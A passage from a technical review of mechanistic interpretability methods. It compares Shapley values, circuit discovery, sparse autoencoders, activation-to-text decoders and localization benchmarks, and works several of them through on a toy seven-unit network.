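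Unnatural combinations of components are a more serious problem for Shapley values than for single ablations. When components are added in random order, each one joins with half of the others missing on average, so much of its score can reflect its effect in a badly damaged network. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows how misleading this can be for input features, using a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring because SHAP also evaluates the function off the ring, where its values can hide the dependence.

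Their solution is to shuffle each feature's values independently across the dataset and average the absolute SHAP values over the shuffled data. A feature with a small average is then safe to discard, and this also holds for KernelSHAP. However, shuffling activations would produce even more combinations that the model never reaches.

Another option is to fill in missing values with ones that are likely given the values present. This avoids unnatural combinations but can credit components the model doesn't use. Suppose the main and contrast inputs of the seven-unit network are equally likely. Before any unit is added, the expected value of F is 5.5. Knowing the value of a, c, e1 or e2 is enough to identify the main input and raise the expectation to 9, so each of the four gets a quarter of the 3.5-point difference, or 0.875. The unused unit a therefore gets as much credit as c.

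### Equal credit for different structures

A pair of Shapley values also doesn't show how two components work together. Units e1 and e2 get 2 points each because either one is enough. If m required both, as in an AND gate, they would still get 2 points each, but ablating either one would then remove 4 points instead of none. The Shapley-Taylor index solves this by scoring pairs as well as single units. In the original network, it gives e1 and e2 4 points each and the pair −4. In the AND version, it gives each unit zero and the pair 4.

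A component's positive and negative contributions can cancel out. Ghorbani and Zou mention a case where performance is good only if two neurons are both present or both absent. If performance is 1 in those two cases and 0 when only one neuron is present, each neuron lowers performance by 1 when it joins first and raises it by 1 when it joins second. Both neurons therefore get a Shapley value of zero, although removing either one from the full network reduces performance from 1 to 0.

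A component's score also depends on which other components the researcher includes as players. If the researcher adds d and m to the upstream units, c's 3 points are split between c and d, and c's score falls to 1.5. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher included many components along the same path.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For sufficiently flexible models, a test based only on a feature's score can't be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at determining how the model responds to changes in that feature near its current value. An example is testing whether increasing the feature raises the output.

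A model with one feature shows why, because completeness forces the score to equal the output at the current value minus the average output over the baseline data. Changing the model far from the current value can therefore produce any score without affecting the model's behavior near that value. The theorem extends this to many features, provided the class of models is flexible enough to combine any local behavior with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

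The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for someone who receives only a prediction and its explanation. In their framework, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

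These results rule out some common inferences from Shapley values, such as concluding from a score of zero that the model ignores a feature. They matter less for the search for components, where researchers usually want to know what happens when a component is absent, not when its value changes slightly. Researchers with access to the network can also check a score by running more experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. Ablating each head alone and then both together can settle whether two heads with equal Shapley values are redundant, and this takes far fewer runs.

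## Circuits, feature dictionaries and other methods that fit several groups

Attribution patching and relevance patching differ only in the rules for the backward pass, yet *Mechanist* puts the first under causal attribution and the second under gradient detection. Both would belong under causal attribution if methods were sorted by what they estimate, or under gradient detection if sorted by what they calculate. Gradient detection is the more useful group for them because both scores have the weaknesses of gradients.

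Other methods are hard to classify because they do more than compute a score. It helps to describe each one by the component it scores, the signal it uses, and its search, which is the procedure that turns scores into a final selection. Attribution patching only sorts the scores, while in circuit discovery the search makes up most of the method.

### Circuit discovery

Each part of a transformer receives as input the sum of what earlier parts wrote to the residual stream. The connection from part u to part v is u's term in v's sum. To remove it, a researcher replaces that term for v alone, while every other part still receives u's normal output. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output.

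Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests these connections one at a time:

1. Start with the whole network and work backward from the output.
2. Replace the value that one connection carries with its value on the contrast input, and measure how far the model's output distribution moves, using KL divergence.
3. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, leave the replacement in place for good. Otherwise, undo it.
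4. Go on to the next connection.

The signal is the measured effect of an intervention. The search removes candidates greedily, so each decision depends on the earlier ones.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these tests with an estimate:

effect of removing u → v ≈ (u′ − u) · (gradient of F with respect to v's input)

Here u and u′ are the outputs of the earlier part on the main and contrast inputs. This method applies attribution patching to connections and scores all of them at once. The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients instead of a single gradient, which reduces problems from saturation.

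Six connections in the seven-unit network are relevant to these methods. In the table, F stands in for the output distribution, and ACDC tests e1 before e2.

| Connection | ACDC | EAP score | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| b → F | removed | 0 | 0 |
| d → F | kept | −3 | −3 |
| m → F | kept | −4 | −4 |
| c → d | kept | −3 | −3 |
| e1 → m | removed | 0 | −2 |
| e2 → m | kept | 0 | −2 |
| **F with only the chosen connections** | **9** | **5** | **9** |

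For the last row, every connection outside the circuit carries its contrast value. Because of saturation, EAP misses both inputs to m, while EAP-IG finds them. ACDC removes e1 because e2 is still there, then keeps e2 because e1 is gone. If it had tested e2 first, it would have kept e1 instead, and that circuit would have worked just as well.

Two later methods learn which connections to keep. Edge Pruning gives every connection an adjustable switch and uses gradient descent to turn off as many as possible while preserving the behavior. DiscoGP does the same but sets removed connections to zero, so the remaining ones must perform the task without contrast values. Putting these methods in the gradient group would be misleading, because they use gradients to guide the search but evaluate the output of a network with many connections removed at once.

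A search can also start without a chosen behavior. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* scores neurons by activation times gradient on ten million prompts, links neurons that score highly on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and divides the graph into tightly linked groups. One group of six neurons makes Llama 3.1 8B choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, the researchers kept only these six and four that are always on, and the model's predictions after "an" hardly changed.

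### Whether a behavior has one circuit

ACDC found two equally good circuits in the seven-unit network, but that example doesn't show how often this happens in real models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran DiscoGP on GPT-2 several times with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier runs. On the task with Mary and John, they found one circuit of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, but the two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their distinct connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

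Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit across the 20 runs. The penalty was not the main reason, since 20 runs that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 connections in common. ACDC's circuits also varied with the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. They had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in every run. Changing only the names in the sentences changed the circuit that EAP found.

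Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If each connection adds a small amount to the logits, many different subsets of connections will add up to nearly the same total, and the small differences between them won't change a prediction that has some margin. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid realizations of a behavior.

They also argue that these alternatives are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads. The evidence for this is weaker, because their main test zeroes about 96% of the model's connections, and a circuit that works under those conditions may work differently from the intact model.

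Their smallest circuit is an example of this problem. It has three connections, from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With only these connections, the model gets 86.7% of the sentences right. But Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified head 7 as a negative name mover, which suppresses the names it attends to. Its queries and keys receive no input in this circuit, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", and so favor the right answer. The full model does not need this mechanism, because removing any one of the three connections leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher.

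The number of possible circuits also depends on how much of the output a circuit has to reproduce. The least similar pair of circuits found by Edge Pruning overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. These results are good evidence against speaking of "the" circuit for a behavior, at least when a circuit only has to choose one name over another. They don't show that the model contains 20 separate mechanisms for making that choice.

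### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The way researchers train an SAE supports the decision of Zhang and colleagues to treat its features as components. An encoder turns an activation vector x into feature activations a:

a = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ is the sum of features that approximates x, and g is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU. Training adjusts the encoder weights W, the directions f_j and the constants to minimize

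‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

over a large sample of activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance. Nothing in the formula refers to a behavior or a target, so training an SAE doesn't locate anything until a researcher scores the features with some signal.

Transcoders have the same structure, but they are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so their features can replace the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

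Attribution graphs combine such features with a circuit search. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) hold the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed for one prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is the score of a connection. They remove the features and connections with little influence on the output, and the rest form the graph. The scores are a gradient signal, which is exact for the replacement model only, because everything nonlinear between its features is fixed. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct goes into the graph as an error term, which has no interpretation.

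*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes dividing a network into parts from describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions. If these steps are independent, it should be possible to change the components without changing the signal, or vice versa.

### Neurons against SAE features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did both. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The target was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. They ranked neurons or SAE features, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. They scored each circuit by

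(F with the circuit − F with nothing) / (F of the full model − F with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every component has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole logit difference. They also ablated the circuit itself to check that the difference disappeared.

Earlier work had favored SAE features, partly because it compared them with the coordinates of each MLP's output instead of its neurons. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives neurons a special role that output coordinates lack. Switching to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but with integrated gradients as the signal, they were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Using relevance patching instead closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for a nearly perfect score.

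The apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from comparing them with the wrong components and using a weaker signal. This result covers one grammatical task, though Arora and colleagues found support for it in two Gemma 2 models. They also repeated a well-known cross-layer transcoder study in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions suggested a clear role, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. However, they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

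Neuron circuits can be small and still vary from prompt to prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used the same signals to search for both circuits made of heads and whole MLPs and circuits made of neurons, in five models on six tasks. They built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then counted the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. With EAP-IG, these recurring components made up 88.6% of a typical example's circuit for heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% for neurons.

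The circuits of heads and MLPs were less specific to their tasks, however. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks. With neurons, a task's own circuit mattered far more than the others. A researcher studying heads and MLPs could therefore conclude that a model uses the same components for every task, while one studying neurons could conclude that it handles each example differently.

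Changing the signal altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task and the same heads and MLPs, circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Scores that mix signals

Activation times gradient uses both size and slope, so it could belong to either group. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, use a formula that can move from one group to the other:

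score of a neuron = average of |gradient|^α × |activation|

With α = 0 the score is the size of the activation, and with α = 1 it is the size of activation times gradient. They set α to 0 for LLaVA, where activation size alone seemed sufficient, and to 1 for InstructBLIP. Both models answer questions about images. They then zeroed neurons in order of score until the output became meaningless. This took five neurons in LLaVA for every kind of image tested, and between 1,200 and 10,600 in InstructBLIP. Since the two rankings use different signals, it isn't clear how much of this gap reflects a difference between the models.

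A sensible rule is to classify a mixed score by whether it depends on the target. If the score uses gradients at all, changing the target can change the ranking, and the score has the weaknesses of gradients. The length of the vector a neuron writes is also a mixed score, but it combines only activation and weight magnitudes, which don't depend on the target.

Neural feature learning puts a magnitude and a gradient in the same family. Its components are directions in a layer's input. For a direction v of length one,

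vᵀ(WᵀW)v = ‖Wv‖²

vᵀ(average of ggᵀ)v = average of (g · v)²

The first line measures how strongly the layer's weights W respond to v. The second measures how steeply the output changes along v, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's input. In each case, the method finds the directions with the largest values, which are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix.

WᵀW and the averaged ggᵀ can disagree. If a neuron has large input weights but nothing later uses its output, as with unit a in the seven-unit network, its input direction is prominent in WᵀW but absent from the averaged ggᵀ. This family of methods relies on the deep neural feature ansatz, the hypothesis that training aligns the two sets of directions. Where this holds, a researcher could learn from the weights alone what would otherwise take many backward passes. The hypothesis is therefore useful to test,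 but it doesn't justify treating the two measurements as one signal.

### Descriptions in words

The methods in *Mechanist*'s multimodal family also use different signals. CLIP-Dissect records how strongly a unit in a vision model responds to each of many images. It then uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches each word in a list, and labels the unit with the word whose matches most resemble the unit's responses. This procedure starts with a unit and searches for a word. A researcher can instead start with a word and rank the units, which makes the score a kind of selectivity. Zennit-CRP, the other method in the family, traces relevance backward through the network, so its signal belongs with relevance patching. Both methods output a description in terms of visual concepts.

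None of the eleven families covers trained decoders that describe activations in sentences. One example is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment, and the researchers add the vectors to the oracle's own states at those tokens. The training tasks include classifying texts, predicting the words before or after a vector's position, and answering questions about the instructions the other model received.

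Asking an oracle a yes-or-no question serves the same purpose as a probe, without new training for each property. A probe's weaknesses are worse in an oracle, because the predictor is an entire language model that can guess from context. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if it recurs often enough.

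Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together without needing known answers. One copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained pairs account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

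The objective is the reconstruction term of an SAE, with a written description in place of a few features. This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalizing drift, but the descriptions still include false details. For example, if the input is about a dynasty, the description might name a king from that dynasty whom the input never mentions.

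These descriptions can still help to locate information. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The researchers counted mentions of languages in the descriptions at each token and found that the language the model would switch to was present well before the model wrote in it, which is evidence of decodability. To test whether a described state affects the output, they edited a description of the model planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", replacing the rabbit with a mouse, and reconstructed a vector from both the original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's state changed the rhyme about half the time.

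*Understanding AI from the Inside* covers such decoders in the same chapter as vocabulary projection and probing. This seems right, since all three read information from a vector.

### Component, signal and search

The table describes the difficult cases in these terms.

| Method | Component | Signal | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Any activation | Gradient estimate of patching | Sort the scores |
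| Relevance patching | Any activation | The same estimate with a modified backward pass | Sort the scores |
| ACDC | Connections | Measured effect of a replacement | Remove one at a time, from the output backward |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Connections | Gradient estimate of a replacement | Keep the largest scores |
| Edge Pruning and DiscoGP | Connections | Output with many connections removed | Train a switch for each connection |
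| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features and their connections | Gradient with nonlinear steps held fixed | Remove parts with little influence |
| Neuron communities | Neurons | Activation times gradient | Group neurons that score highly together |
| Neural feature learning | Directions in a layer's input | Weight size or gradient | Find the leading eigenvectors |
| CLIP-Dissect | Vision units | Match between responses and words | Choose the best word for each unit |
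| Activation-to-text decoders | Layer states | Decodability | The researcher chooses the states |

This puts attribution patching and relevance patching side by side and accommodates text decoders without adding a new family. It also helps locate the source of disagreements between studies. If two studies rank connections by their measured effect but return different circuits, the cause may be the order in which they removed connections, a difference that a list of signals alone would not include. SAEs and transcoders have no rows of their own because they supply entries for the second column. A researcher who reports "an SAE analysis" has therefore named only the component, and readers still need to know how the study scored and selected the features.

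## What happens when several signals are tested on the same model

Almost every signal ranks the units in the seven-unit network differently. In the table, the probe reads one unit at a time, and the Shapley values cover only the five upstream units, with zero as the baseline.

| Signal | a | b | c | d | m | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size on the main input | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
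| Probe accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct contribution to F | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in F under zero ablation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in F with the contrast value | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in F with the main value | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 2 | 3 | – | – | 2 | 2 |

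Size and probe accuracy don't depend on F, and both rank the unused unit a highest, alone or in a tie. The other signals all score unit a at zero, and those that score d and m match exactly on each. Their scores for b, c, e1 and e2 differ.

Researchers compare signals on trained models by intervening on the components each signal selects, or by planting information in known components and checking which signals locate it.

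### Eight scores for the same neurons

The cleanest comparison changes only the score. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* does this for the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. On each of a million prompts, the researchers used each score to select five neurons per layer. For each score, they grouped neurons that were often selected together, then tested the groups on 852,263 prompts.

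A group counted as explaining a prompt if it passed three tests in at least one layer. Zeroing the group and zeroing the whole layer each had to change the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Zeroing everything except the group had to change it little (at most 0.2). A few neurons that are always on stayed active in the last two tests.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
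| Activation × gradient of the top token's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
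| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Changing the target lowered performance by about one percentage point, while dropping the gradient lowered it by seven. Activation size may have performed poorly because it doesn't depend on the prediction under study. Differences in scale between neurons seem a less likely explanation, since multiplying by the length of the output weights removes those differences and improved performance by only 0.02 points.

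The shuffled baseline is harder to beat than random neurons would be, because all its neurons came from successful groups found by activation × gradient, the best-performing score. The researchers built the baseline by swapping neurons between these groups within each layer. Activation size may therefore still select better neurons than a random draw does.

The tests also favor activation × gradient, the score that performed best. They zero neurons and measure the change in the prediction, and activation × gradient estimates how zeroing a neuron changes the log-probability of the top token. A score that found neurons important in some other sense would not rank higher for it. Even the best score left about 90% of prompts unexplained, so the comparison covers only predictions that a small group of neurons can support.

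### Planted and memorized text

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested localization methods on models in which they already knew which neurons had been trained to memorize a sentence. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose 1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested how well each method found the trained neurons when it selected 1% of the neurons in every layer.

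Two of the methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from network pruning. They learn a switch for each neuron, much as Edge Pruning does for connections. The table shows the percentage of trained neurons that each method found.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | – |
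| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activation × length of output weights | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Zeroing measures each neuron's effect exactly, yet it did about as badly as integrated gradients, so the gradient method's approximation error can't be the main problem. When a sentence is spread over hundreds or thousands of neurons, removing one may change very little. Results from smaller sets of trained neurons fit this explanation. When Chang and colleagues trained only 0.1% of GPT-2's neurons, zeroing found 54.1% of them, almost as many as Hard Concrete (56.4%). But the ranking of the methods also changed with these smaller sets. In Pythia 2.8B, activation size found 21.6% of the trained neurons, ahead of integrated gradients (18.0%) and zeroing (16.5%).

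This test measures how well a method finds the neurons where a sentence was stored, so a method loses a point for selecting an untrained neuron even if the model needs that neuron to produce the sentence. A sentence forced into randomly chosen neurons may also be stored differently from one learned in ordinary training.

A second benchmark therefore used text that the models had already memorized, with 505 sequences for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. The researchers zeroed the selected neurons and checked whether the model could still continue the text. Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. According to Chang and colleagues, the two benchmarks rank the five methods in the same order. With every method, zeroing the neurons selected for one sequence also damaged the model's memory of others.

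### The MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, covers more tasks and has two tracks. One track scores methods for finding circuits. It uses the same kind of ratio as Arora and colleagues, where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. The score is the average distance of this ratio from 1 across ten circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The average is taken over the share of connections kept, so half of its weight falls on circuits with more than half of the model's connections. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that a method finds small circuits.

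The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the task with Mary and John. The score for this model is an AUROC, where higher is better. The table gives the first published results, from April 2025. MIB's public leaderboards accept newer methods.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
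| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – |
| EAP, contrast values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Learned switches | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Similarity of output and input | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Patching each connection worked best on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen, and it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and partly because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Methods that learn switches consider many connections at once, but they didn't beat EAP-IG overall.

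As with the neuron scores, methods score higher on the benchmark when they resemble its test. The benchmark evaluates circuits by setting the removed connections to their contrast values. EAP with contrast values scored higher than EAP with mean values on all four ordinary tests in the table, but slightly lower on the known circuit.

The other track tests how well methods find the features of a layer's state that hold a particular intermediate result. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the model might first compute the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. A method selects features for the position, and the benchmark patches in their values from another question. The score is the percentage of patches after which the model gives the letter at the new position.

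On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, directions learned with DAS scored 76% averaged over layers. A learned selection of the state's ordinary coordinates scored 63%, a learned selection of SAE features scored 54%, and the whole state scored 43%. The DAS result may partly reflect directions the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues warn. The comparison between SAE features and ordinary coordinates is fairer because both used the same selection procedure.

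All the methods did badly at finding the carried digit in two-digit addition, and in Gemma they did no better than chance. This may be because the model doesn't add by carrying digits, in which case no method could have succeeded.

### A causal and a decodability ranking

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared signals used for different purposes. They gave five Qwen and Gemma models prompts containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked the models to copy one of the two. They used ablation and patching to find the attention heads that mattered, then discarded those that failed checks against control questions, which left between one and nine heads in each model. A linear probe on these heads recognized copying prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy on new examples.

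The researchers then ranked the individual entries of the heads' output vectors in two ways. The causal ranking was based on how much the right answer's log-probability fell when they zeroed each entry. The other used information gain, which measures how much knowing an entry's value reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt is a copying prompt or an ordinary question. The two rankings had the same top entry in one of the five models. In three others, the top entries differed but were in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

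Disagreement between signals about which entry ranks first is weak evidence of a deep conflict. If many entries distinguish the prompts almost perfectly, like the six units tied at 100% in the seven-unit network, small differences decide which one comes first. Kadir and colleagues also ran the search only once per model.

Their tests on other data are more informative. A probe on the top causal entry alone reached an AUROC of at least 0.969 in four models but only 0.665 in Qwen3-8B, where a probe on the single remaining head reached 1.000. On records from a different source, the probes on whole heads still reached at least 0.971. The probes on single entries fell to between 0.285 and 0.866, and three of the five were below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

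Even the probes on whole heads partly detected the wording of the question. In both Gemma models, they flagged every copying question that had no record to copy from.

### Locating and editing

Researchers have often checked a location by changing it and seeing whether the behavior changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence unless the same change works less well elsewhere. They tested nine layers of GPT-J with ROME, a method that edits one MLP weight matrix to replace a fact with a chosen false one. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

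ROME's success score averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This weakens the result but doesn't explain all the evidence. The researchers also used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and make other changes. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Its clearest contribution was on an artificial task that copied the design of causal tracing, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

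Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. If so, tracing would locate the states that carry a fact, which may differ from the places where an edit can take effect. Chang and colleagues preferred zeroing neurons to editing weights for a similar reason: an optimized edit can succeed even in weights that don't store the information.

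*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adds two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports close agreement among tracing, gradients and knockouts for windows of ten layers, but neighboring windows share nine layers, which smooths the curves and probably raises the correlations. When the researchers edited facts in windows of four layers, editing success had a rank correlation with tracing of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Edits in Dream continued to work well in later layers, where all three localization scores had dropped, so better localization would not have predicted their success.

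### Locations that move during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also change which components are important. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly searched for circuits while fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured each connection's effect by patching and added up how much the effects had changed since the start. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. Many important components changed even on a gender task that the model could already do with more than 85% accuracy.

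Some of this movement may be measurement noise. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits from two random samples of the same data, with no training in between. In one experiment, the rankings of connections correlated at 0.96 for MLPs but only 0.78 for attention. They take low agreement as a sign that the model is still refining the skill, but it could also mean that the search is less reliable for attention.

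Their practical test doesn't depend on that interpretation. They found the 800 weight matrices that seemed most important for arithmetic and trained only those. This gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but it wasn't clearly better than training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP weights, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer weights. Choosing the matrices from a circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning did help. This is evidence that location matters, though the method requires fine-tuning the model twice.

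Localization had a small advantage in making a model forget hazardous biology knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 26.4% with located matrices and 28.4% with random ones, while accuracy on an unrelated test was 45.7% and 44.1%, respectively. Located and random matrices worked almost equally well for removing the skill of continuing repeated patterns. Chen and colleagues say the results differ because knowledge depends more on MLPs, whose circuits move less. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only two tasks and a gap of two points.

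### Error, different questions or redundancy

Some disagreements between signals come from errors, as when attribution patching misestimates the effect of true patching. Effects measured by true patching can also be unreliable if they are based on few examples, as may have happened with MIB's patching of connections.

When signals measure different things, measuring them more accurately won't make their results agree. For example, unit b scores 2 under zero ablation and 0 with its contrast value, and both scores are exact. This kind of difference also seems to explain the gap between tracing and editing in Dream, and at least part of the gap between causal effect and information gain.

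Redundancy can make even two measured interventions disagree, as with e1 and e2. The six neurons that make Llama choose a word starting with a vowel after "an" are a real example. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tested every subset of them, with nearly all other neurons in their layers zeroed. With all six present, the KL divergence from the normal prediction was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Restoring only the strongest neuron brought it back down to 0.68. Removing the neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, even though the strongest would look essential if they were restored one at a time. Some groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from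 0.05 to 7.37.

Agreement between signals can also mislead if they share a weakness. Gradient × activation and zero ablation both give e1 a score of zero. Integrated gradients and zero ablation both missed most of the neurons in which Chang and colleagues had planted a sentence. The attribution methods in Xie and Al-Moubayed's test of SHAP had the same problem. Agreement is stronger evidence when the signals fail for different reasons, as when a gradient score and a joint ablation select the same group.

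## How a researcher chooses a method

No signal did best in every comparison, so a researcher has to choose a method that suits the task. This is easier if the researcher asks questions in a sensible order.

### Five questions in order

1. What should the result show? A probe or a projection onto the vocabulary can show that a component contains some information. To show that the model uses the component, the researcher has to remove it, or replace its value with one the model normally produces, and see the behavior change. To show only that changing the component can change the behavior, steering is enough.
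2. What access does the researcher have? Magnitude, projection and probes only require reading weights or activations. Ablation and patching require software that can overwrite activations during a run, and gradient methods require a backward pass. With access only through a company's interface, a researcher can study answers but can't score components. *Mechanist* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about people's beliefs, but could look for the responsible heads only in open models.
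3. Are there labels or a contrast input? Probes need labels, and patching needs a contrast input. Without either, the researcher can still zero components or multiply activations by gradients, with the model's own top prediction as the target.
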